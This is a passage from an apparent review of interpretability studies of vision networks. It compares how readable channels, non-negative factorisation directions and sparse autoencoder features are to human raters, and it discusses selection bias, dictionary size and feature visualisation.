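$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how strongly each example uses it. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, directions cannot cancel each other out, and the results tend to be sparse. For every channel, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorised the activations into ten directions and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They then chose new reference and query photographs according to that direction.

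Experiment I used the usual procedure. Experiment II matched the subjects of the weakly activating images to those of the strongly activating ones as far as possible, so that people could not succeed just by ruling out subjects unrelated to the channel, such as monkeys. Experiment III kept this matching and replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with images made by MACO.

| Experiment | Correct for channels | Correct for learned directions | Advantage of directions in layer4 |
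|---|---|---|---|
| I: photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% | 8.2 points |
| II: photographs with matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 17.1 points |
| III: photographs and MACO images | 74.1% | 80.0% | 18.9 points |

The learned directions did significantly better in all three experiments, and their advantage grew significantly with depth. Colin and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the advantage grew because people's accuracy rose with depth for learned directions and hardly changed for channels. This reading assumes that the model's baseline is the learned directions, as the signs of its coefficients imply. In Experiment I, the log-odds of a correct answer then rose by 0.08 with each step of depth for directions and by 0.02 for channels. The slopes were 0.07 and −0.02 in Experiment II, and 0.05 and −0.01 in Experiment III. The small slopes for channels fit the weak relationship between depth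 and accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues found for ResNet-50's units.

The larger advantage in Experiment II suggests that the usual task makes deep channels look more interpretable than they are. A unit near the output tends to respond to only a few classes, so people can often rule out the wrong photograph by its subject. However, the overall difference between Experiments I and II was not statistically significant, and the matching was often only approximate.

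Only Experiment III included optimised images, and people did worse in it than in Experiment II. For channels in the deepest layers, accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 80.2% in Experiment I. Accuracy for the learned directions in layer4 was still about 87%, but the five photographs that remained on each side may have been enough to answer from. The experiment provides no evidence that the optimised images themselves became readable.

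The choice of direction also affected the result. When Colin and colleagues instead chose the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs, rather than across the top 300, accuracy was 81%, no longer significantly better than for channels (p = 0.16). Under either rule, they tested only one of the ten directions. The other nine might be harder to interpret, and understanding the whole layer would require them too.

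Except in layer1, removing a learned direction from the activations lowered the class logit more than removing a channel did, and this difference also grew with depth. The directions therefore contribute to the network's classifications as well as being convenient for sorting photographs. A revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), has since appeared in a journal. In a separate 2026 study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that tests of single neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

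### Late layers in newer networks

The most systematic comparison across depth is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for which Kim, Kim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders at every layer. For each layer, they mixed 640 displays of sparse features and raw neurons. Raters marked each display as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the sparse features more interpretable than the raw neurons at every layer.

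Kim and colleagues' interpretability scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, the reverse of what Olah and colleagues saw in GoogLeNet. Some middle-layer features responded to abstract things, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, which took raters more effort to recognise. The study differed from the GoogLeNet catalogue in its network, its unit and its images, which were photographs with the most active patches and classes marked. Even so, the ratings show that interpretability need not fall near the output.

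Late sparse features still vary widely between networks. In Colin and colleagues' clicking task, where a score of 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled classes and 71 for DINOv2, a transformer of similar size trained without labels. Features confined to a small part of the image tended to be easier to locate and describe. People were most confident describing DINOv2's features, although their descriptions of them agreed least.

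A network's training data may also matter. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined the final stage of a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained to classify aircraft. The autoencoder's features were only partly interpretable, and some were still polysemantic.

### Selected features and missing images

Olah and colleagues published an image for every channel of 5b, whereas studies of sparse features usually show only features selected after training. Gorton's main figure has one interpretable feature for each layer, and Colin and colleagues chose the features that contributed most to the network's predictions, after excluding any active on more than 10% of image patches. Such choices are reasonable for many purposes, but they may leave out the features that are hardest to interpret, so a few good sparse features can't be fairly compared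 with a typical 5b channel.

The size of the dictionary also affects how readable its features are. A larger dictionary can replace a broad dog feature with narrower ones for particular breeds, which are easier to recognise because their photographs look more alike. With 16 times as many features as channels, a dictionary for 5b would have 16,384, enough for 16 per class. Some of the meaning recovered from 5b might then be just the class labels, which are already available one linear layer later. To compare channels and dictionary features fairly, researchers would need to know how much of the layer's activity the readable features account for, as well as how many there are.

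*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that measures of structure carry over from language models to vision, but measures of meaning have to be adapted to images. A useful control would be to train the same dictionary on a network with random weights. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the machine interpretability score, so some apparently meaningful features could come from the photographs rather than from anything the network learned.

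Much of this evidence also relies on photographs. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, explain each feature with real images and test the explanation by manipulating the feature inside the network. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that the most strongly activating images may not explain a feature that is not confined to one part of the picture. For instance, a photograph of a whole street does not show which combination of things is needed to activate the feature.

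*SALVE* (2025) does apply feature visualisation to sparse features. It maximises the activation of a feature that is prominent for a particular class, with the usual penalties and random transformations. This can be difficult because a sparse feature is inactive for most images, probably including most noise, and an inactive feature gives the optimiser no gradient. Maximising the feature's direction avoids this problem, but overlapping features can then also raise the score, as the cat and the fox did for the car direction. The image may therefore stay abstract even when the photographs that activate the feature make clear what it detects, which could be what Bozoukov saw in 4a to 4e.
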